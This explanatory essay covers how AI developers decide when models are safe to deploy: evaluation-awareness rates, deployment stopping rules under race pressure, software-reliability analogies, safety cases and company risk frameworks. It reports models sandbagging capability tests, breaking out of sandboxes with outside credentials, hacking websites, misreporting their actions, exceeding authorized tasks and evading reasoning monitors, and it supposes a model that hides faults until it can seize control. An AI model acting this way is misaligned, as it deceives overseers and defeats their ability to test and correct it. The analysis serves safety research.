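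Anthropic has measured how often its models recognize tests. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored that high in 43% of transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

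These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes the company for saying little about how recognizing a test changes the model's behavior. Recognition does no harm if the model would have acted the same way without it. Developers could therefore aim for consistent behavior, even if they cannot stop models from recognizing tests.

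Another Anthropic result shows why the size of the effect matters. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. In most of them, a model could succeed only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, except a version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards.

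Recognition probably does not explain most of that fall. If Mythos 5.2 recognized 43% of these scenarios and always behaved well in them, it broke out in 5.4% of the others, far below 39%. For recognition to explain the whole fall, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognize about 92% of the scenarios and the old model none. However, the 43% comes from different tests, and a scenario that a model can solve only by breaking out may be easier to recognize.

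If a model recognizes capability tests and underperforms on them, researchers may also think they have more time before dangerous AI than they do. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It also did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, while an outside evaluator found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized that it was being tested and did worse than it could have, though the evaluators might simply have tested different skills.

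OpenAI has proposed that developers track test recognition during training and block a training run if it exceeds a set threshold, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a threshold covered only what a model writes, training could satisfy it by teaching the model not to mention that it suspects a test. A threshold based on the model's internal states would be harder to satisfy this way, unless developers also trained the model to change the readings of those states.

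### When to stop checking

Since no test gives certainty, developers must decide when they are sure enough. Suppose a careful developer has a method that is right with probability *p*, and *p* rises as research continues. If the developer deploys its system, the race ends, with a good outcome if the method is right and a catastrophe if it is wrong. Until then, an unsafe rival may deploy first, at a constant hazard rate λ, and cause a catastrophe. If the developer plans to deploy at time *t*, the chance of a good outcome is

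e^(−λ*t*) × *p*(*t*).

The slope of this expression is e^(−λ*t*) × (*p*′ − λ*p*), where *p*′ is the rate at which *p* is rising. The developer should therefore continue as long as

*p*′ > λ*p*.

With *p* at 70% and λ at 12% a year, that means continuing the research while *p* rises by more than 8.4 percentage points a year, or 0.7 points a month. Bostrom's rule for launching superintelligence has a similar form, with deaths from other causes in place of the unsafe rival.

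The table assumes that *p* starts at 70% and that each year of research halves the remaining doubt.

| Yearly hazard of an unsafe rival | Deploy when *p* reaches | Time until then | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 3.4 years | 91% |
| 5% | 93% | 2.2 years | 84% |
| 12% | 85% | 1.0 years | 75% |
| 30% | 70% | None | 70% |

Under the rule, a developer facing a hazard of 30% should deploy a system that it thinks has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anything that slows the rival would greatly help such a developer. An agreement that lowered the hazard from 30% to 5% would raise the chance of a good outcome by 14 percentage points.

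The rule also assumes the rival's system is certain to be unsafe. If it has a chance *s* of being safe, the developer should continue while *p*′ > λ(*p* − *s*). With *s* at 40%, the required rise in *p* falls from 0.7 points a month to 0.3. If the rival's system is more likely to be safe than the developer's, the developer should let the rival go first. If deploying a safe system would not stop an unsafe rival from appearing later, the developer gains nothing by hurrying and should continue as long as *p* is rising.

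Testing alone does not raise *p* on average, because the possible rise after a pass balances the possible fall after a failure. A test is useful because researchers can go back to work if the method fails. The method that has passed one test has a 50% chance of being finished. Suppose that if it failed a second, independent test, further research would have a 30% chance of leading to a good outcome. With λ at 12%, the second test would be worth waiting for if it took less than about 13 months. A test with the same blind spot as the first would not be worth waiting even a day for, because it would reject a finished method almost as often as it caught an unfinished one that could still be saved.

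When several developers each apply the rule, the most optimistic one deploys first. Suppose five developers estimate when a method will be ready, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of one year. The first to declare it ready will do so about 14 months too early on average, even if none of them is biased. Each could correct for this by waiting longer than its own estimate suggests, but a developer that fears losing the race has little reason to.

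### Stopping rules for software

Software companies have faced a milder version of this problem for decades. In 1988 the statisticians Dalal and Mallows studied when a company should stop testing a program, given that testing costs money and faults cost more to fix after release. Suppose testing costs $50,000 a month, a fault costs an extra $100,000 if customers find it, and each remaining fault has a 10% chance of turning up in the next month of testing. The company should stop when it expects about five faults to remain.

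If a single remaining fault would cause a catastrophe, the calculation changes. Let R be the expected number of faults left and μ the rate at which testing finds each of them. If the number left follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that none is left is e^(−R), and the stopping rule becomes

μ × R > λ.

Researchers should continue as long as they expect to find serious faults faster than unsafe rivals arrive. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding each remaining fault in a given month, and an unsafe rival has a 1% chance of arriving. They should then stop when R, the expected number of remaining faults, falls to 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance that no fault remains.

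This version is easier to apply, because researchers can see how often they are finding serious faults. If they found one last month, they have probably not finished. A lack of recent discoveries is weaker evidence that they have finished, because dangerous faults could remain that their tests cannot detect.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini argued that a run of tests without failures can support only modest claims about reliability. If a system completes *n* tasks without failing, and testers knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand, it has only about an even chance of completing the next *n* without failing. To be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a million tasks, they would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is hard if the system can tell when it is being tested.

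Very rare failures can matter when a model does millions of tasks. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one incident for every 47,000 runs. If breaches were equally rare elsewhere, an audit of 1,800 scenarios would have a 96% chance of containing none.

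Anthropic did not notice these incidents until it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. A clean record is good evidence only if testers would notice a failure. If they notice one failure in ten, they need ten times as many tests to support the same claim.

### How AI companies decide

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without asking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

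Testing worked in this case, because OpenAI found a fault and acted on it. But the fault would have annoyed customers too. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers liked and that seemed dangerous only in the long run.

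OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Matching an earlier model is a reasonable standard for a product, but researchers can't use it to judge how much of W remains.

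The stopping rule hardly applies to releases like these. Selling GPT-6.1 Astra would not have ended the race, so OpenAI lost little safety by waiting.

#### Safety cases

Since the summer's incidents, OpenAI has begun to base some decisions on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of other dangerous technologies have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of advanced AI should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build or deploy.

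A safety case requires the developer to produce the evidence, by arguing convincingly that a system is safe before releasing it. Weak tests then make release harder, whereas they make it easier when a company releases a model unless someone finds a problem. The argument covers only one system in one setting, so the developer does not have to show that alignment as a whole is finished.

OpenAI's guidelines from September call safety cases an "aspirational north star" and say they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior can emerge at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

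OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier training would give several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, the power to veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, a Safety Advisory Group only recommends safeguards for deployment. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

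Vetoes create the opposite problem to that of the most optimistic developer, because a run must wait for the most cautious reviewer. If three reviewers estimate when a run will be safe, with independent errors of a year, the last one will agree about ten months late on average. But the reviewers will usually see the same test results, so their errors will be similar and a veto will protect less against a blind spot they share.

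Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully followed them, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count any attempt at misbehavior as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. In the software model, that would give researchers more discoveries from which to estimate how many faults remain.

#### Anthropic's risk ratings

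Anthropic publishes a chain of claims and a rating in words. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them misbehave without the company's monitoring catching them. Later claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

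The report acknowledges that many of the later claims depend on the first. Suppose four kinds of monitoring each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all four miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can hide from all of them, all four miss it at least once in 20 cases. The report lists this possibility among its limitations, along with the possibilities that models recognize tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities or behavior change suddenly with scale.

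Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. These ratings describe the danger from current models, which could be low because the models are not yet capable enough to do much harm, so a low rating does not imply that the alignment research is nearly complete.

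Outside review can help find blind spots, but it takes time. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk with some reviewer disagreements unresolved because it did not want to delay publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Outside groups add the most when their methods differ from the developer's.

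Companies can also change the standard. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in its August report. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous, even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold. A company that relies on judgment can respond to surprises, but it loses much of the protection that a preset threshold offers against its own optimism.

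### Managing risk one step at a time

Many developers would reply that they never need to declare alignment finished, because they can make each new system safe enough for its intended use, watch how it behaves, and fix what goes wrong before building a stronger one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a version of this in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring the model and cutting it off from the internet. It also tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

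In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on superintelligence that would extend the idea to the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

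Increasing capability in small steps helps if faults appear gradually. Suppose a method has one hidden fault, equally likely to appear at any level of capability between today's and the level at which a failure would be irreversible. If developers cover that range in one step, they find the fault only when it is too late. If they take ten equal steps and would notice the fault at any step before the last, the chance that it first appears at the last step is 10%, and with a hundred steps it falls to 1%.

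The reviews can also delay the deadline. If every developer had to wait a month at each of ten steps, the deadline would come ten months later. In the year-10 example, that would raise the chance of finishing the research in time from 34% to 41%. The delay depends on rivals waiting too, and OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. If each of ten steps carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total is almost 10%. Adding steps reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk of each step enough to outweigh the extra steps.

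Small steps also do little about a system that behaves well until it could succeed in taking control. Such a system would hide its fault until the last step, because people would correct it if it misbehaved earlier. Developers would have to find the fault before that step by other means, such as reading the model's internal states, and their conclusion would have to be right. The date they declare the research finished therefore still matters for the last step, even if they have managed every earlier one by trial and error.

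They may also not know which step is the last. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk. If a model could do irreversible harm from inside a laboratory, its developers would need to be sure it was safe before first using it, possibly months before deciding whether to release it.
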